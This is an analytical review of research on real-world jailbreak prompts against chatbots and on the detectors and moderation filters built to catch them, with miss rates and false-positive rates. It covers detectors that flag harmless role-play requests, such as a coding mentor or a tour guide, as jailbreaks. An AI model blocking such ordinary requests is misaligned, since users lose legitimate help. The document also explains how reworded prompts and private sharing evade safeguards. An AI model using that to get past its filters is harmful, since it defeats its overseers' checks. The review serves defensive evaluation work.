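The advice about private platforms soon became outdated. Until May 2023, new prompt communities usually appeared first on Reddit. They reached prompt-sharing websites last, on average about 20 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Three communities spread mainly through Discord, whose servers people join through invitation links. Some users there asked others not to post the prompts publicly, so that vendors would not notice them.

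In the longer collection, however, more than 75 percent of the jailbreak prompts from September 2023 onward came from prompt-sharing websites, which vendors can monitor much more easily than private chat servers. That share depends partly on which sources the team chose to collect from. Two of the three obscure prompts that worked best against OpenAI's November 2023 update still came from Discord.

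The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the report, although they mention that FlowGPT was investigating. The paper does not show whether the disclosure contributed to OpenAI's November update.

### What combining the three filters could have achieved

Shen and colleagues never ran the three filters together, or with the November 2023 model, so they had not tested their advice to combine defences. Their published figures do allow an estimate. Without a filter, the average attack success rate on GPT-3.5 was 0.685. OpenAI's endpoint let through 0.594 / 0.685 = 0.867 of the successful answers, OpenChatKit's model 0.956 and NeMo Guardrails 0.972. Suppose the misses were independent, meaning that one filter's failure to stop an answer made another's failure no more or less likely. The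 success rate with all three filters would then be

0.685 × 0.867 × 0.956 × 0.972 ≈ 0.552.

The result hardly depends on the assumption that the filters work independently. If no two filters stopped the same answer, their reductions would add up, and the success rate would be 0.545. If the two weaker filters stopped only answers that OpenAI's endpoint also stopped, it would be 0.594. With or without independence, more than half of the attempts would have succeeded, because each filter stopped so few answers. For the most effective prompt, the same calculation gives about 0.53.

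Changing the model made a much larger difference. If the filters had stopped the same proportion of the November model's answers, its average rate would have fallen from 0.103 to about 0.083. The actual figure could be higher or lower because the attempts that still succeeded after the update were not typical of the earlier ones.

### Training a detector on the study's prompts

Two NVIDIA researchers trained a classifier on jailbreak prompts, as the first version had recommended. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) used an embedding model to turn a user's message into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then uses those numbers to decide whether the message is a jailbreak prompt.

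The researchers combined Shen's 1,405 jailbreak prompts with two smaller sets, which left 1,580 after they removed duplicates. They trained the detector on 80 percent of the data and kept the rest for testing. They also compared it with PromptGuard, a detector from Meta:

| Test set | NVIDIA detector: jailbreaks missed | NVIDIA detector: harmless prompts flagged | PromptGuard: jailbreaks missed | PromptGuard: harmless prompts flagged |
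|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out 20 percent | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 50.7% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 18.7% | 2.0% |

JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny considered the most realistic of the three tests, is Shen's own collection, and they do not describe removing from it the prompts they had used for training. Their published rates match the collection from the study's first version, which had 666 jailbreak prompts, since 29 misses out of 666 is 4.35 percent. Those prompts were probably in the training data too.

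This could have greatly lowered the detector's measured miss rate. Suppose the detector recognised every jailbreak prompt it had trained on and missed 21.9 percent of the others. If 80 percent of the test prompts had been in its training data, it would miss 0.2 × 21.9 = 4.4 percent overall, which is the reported figure. The JailbreakHub result may therefore be a poor measure of how well the detector recognises new prompts.

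Even the held-out result may be too favourable, because a random split puts edited copies of the same jailbreak prompt in both the training and test data. A stricter test would keep whole prompt communities out of training, or train on older prompts and test on newer ones. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the detector missed four out of five jailbreaks. A variant with a different embedding model missed only 30 percent of them but wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the other prompts.

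*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar gap. NVIDIA's detector flagged 96.4 percent of Shen's 1,405 prompts but 85.6 percent of AdvBench, a separate set of 520 harmful requests. The researchers suspected that the detector did better on Shen's prompts because it had trained on similar ones. Their own system, which had not trained on jailbreak prompts, flagged 85.7 percent of Shen's prompts. Neither test included harmless prompts, so the results give no false positive rates.

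New prompts would allow fairer tests, but there is little sign that the promised twice-yearly updates have appeared. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still linked to a file in the study's official repository dated 25 December 2023. Michael Backes and Yang Zhang worked on both papers and would probably have known of a newer file. This evidence is only indirect, since the team could have chosen the old dataset even if a newer one existed.

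### Why detectors flag ordinary role-play

A detector must distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary role-play prompts, which also ask the chatbot to play a character. When Shen and colleagues mapped their collected prompts by meaning, some jailbreak prompts lay close to ordinary role-play prompts. Prompts from one jailbreak community, "Start Prompt", formed a separate cluster, so a detector could probably recognise them with less risk of blocking ordinary users.

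PromptGuard caught nearly all the jailbreak prompts in JailbreakHub, but it also flagged half of the prompts that people had shared for ordinary purposes.

A newer benchmark measures this trade-off for current systems. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested specialised detectors alongside general language models that they asked to classify each prompt as harmful or not. One of their four jailbreak sets consisted of 1,364 of Shen's prompts. They gave no false positive rate for that set because nobody had verified that Shen's regular prompts were harmless. For the other three sets, they measured how often each system flagged a harmless request written in the form of a jailbreak:

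| System | Shen's prompts detected | Average detection, four sets | Average false positive rate, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 97.5% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| PIGuard (specialised) | 91.8% | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 84.2% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5-mini (general) | 68.5% | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 68.1% | 77.7% | 14.4% |

Lakera Guard caught almost every jailbreak but also flagged four out of five harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues concluded that the specialised detectors react to the form of a prompt, whether or not the request is harmful. The general models made fewer such mistakes but were slower. GPT-5.2 took about 1.25 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.21 seconds for Lakera Guard.

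These false positive rates do not measure how many ordinary messages each system would block, because few people phrase harmless requests as jailbreaks. One of the three sets also used the same harmless sentence in all 836 of its harmless prompts.

The detection rates on Shen's prompts may also understate the general models' performance. A jailbreak prompt often contains no harmful question until a user adds one. The benchmark counted all 1,364 prompts as harmful, but a model that checked only for harmful requests could reasonably have classified some of them as safe.

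### Filters that cover more kinds of harm

OpenAI has since broadened its moderation filter, as Shen and colleagues advised vendors to do in the first version of their paper. Waibl and colleagues tested the current filter, omni-moderation, on plain requests but did not include it in their jailbreak tests. It detected 74.1 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones. Its detection rate was 95 percent for physical harm, 90 percent for cyber offences and 84 percent for illegal activities, but only 46 percent for privacy violations and 38 percent for harmful manipulation.

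The filter Shen's team tested had no category for malware or fraud, so the high detection rates for cyber offences and illegal activities are consistent with the advice to widen the training data. They do not show how much filters have improved, because the 2023 tests used different questions and checked answers to jailbreak prompts. Qwen3Guard, the best specialised filter on the plain requests, detected 94.9 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The benchmark excluded borderline requests, which would have been harder to classify.

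### A defence that adapts

Chang and colleagues designed GuardrailAgent to keep learning about new jailbreaks, much as the final version had recommended. The system first compares a user's message with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, including Shen's. If it finds no close match, it checks the message against summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak methods. If the message passes, the chatbot responds, and the system compares the response with about 900 responses that earlier jailbreaks had produced. When only this last check catches a jailbreak, the system adds the prompt to its collection. When the system started with an empty collection, its detection rate rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 jailbreak prompts.

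With its full collection of stored prompts, GuardrailAgent detected 87.5% of the prompts in a test that its authors call "in-the-wild", compared with 54.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 49.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a different dataset from Shen's, which avoids the most obvious overlap with the stored prompts. The system also detected every example of two well-known jailbreaks that Chang and colleagues credit to Shen's study, but those results are less impressive because its collection probably contained the same prompts or close copies.

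The team also tested GuardrailAgent against rewording, which had weakened OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard. They used a language model to replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds, to make them look less like the stored ones. About 16 percent got past the first comparison, but only 3.3 percent also got past the check against the research summaries. The rewording was designed to evade only the first comparison, so an attack designed to evade both might do better.

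GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 2.2 percent for OpenAI's filter and 0.1 percent for Llama Guard 4. Only 100 of the harmless prompts involved role-play, and the authors do not say how many of the 16 false positives were among them. The false positive rate for role-play prompts could therefore be as high as 16 percent.

Both false positives that Chang and colleagues describe involved role-play. A software engineer mentoring interns asked for a simple debugging exercise, and a tour guide in Rome asked for a one-day itinerary. The system matched these requests to a "Coding Mentor" prompt and a travel-planning prompt in Shen's jailbreak collection. Chang and colleagues attribute the errors to cautious matching, but the excerpts they print from the two stored prompts look harmless, and Shen's team had relied largely on users' tags to identify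 jailbreak prompts. Some ordinary prompts may therefore have entered the collection by mistake and caused false positives in a filter that used it.

GuardrailAgent also provides some evidence on combining defences. For one test, the team kept only the jailbreak prompts that had produced harmful answers from the chatbot ChatGLM3:

| System | Detected from the prompt | Detected from the prompt or the response |
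|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 43.8% | 45.5% |

Checking the response as well as the prompt added only a few percentage points, so a second check by the same system is a weak backup. GuardrailAgent also took an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 seconds to check a response.

Combining filters could help more, though Chang and colleagues did not test this. On WildJailbreak, PromptGuard detected 0.438 of the prompts, OpenAI's filter 0.492 and Llama Guard 4 0.540. If their misses were independent, the three together would detect 1 − (0.562 × 0.508 × 0.460) = 0.869, almost as many as GuardrailAgent. If the two weaker filters caught only prompts that Llama Guard 4 also caught, the combined rate would stay at 0.540. This overlap matters much more than it did for the 2023 filters, because each of these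 filters catches a substantial share alone. On the study's harmless prompts, the combination would have flagged at most 2.9 percent, the sum of the three false positive rates.
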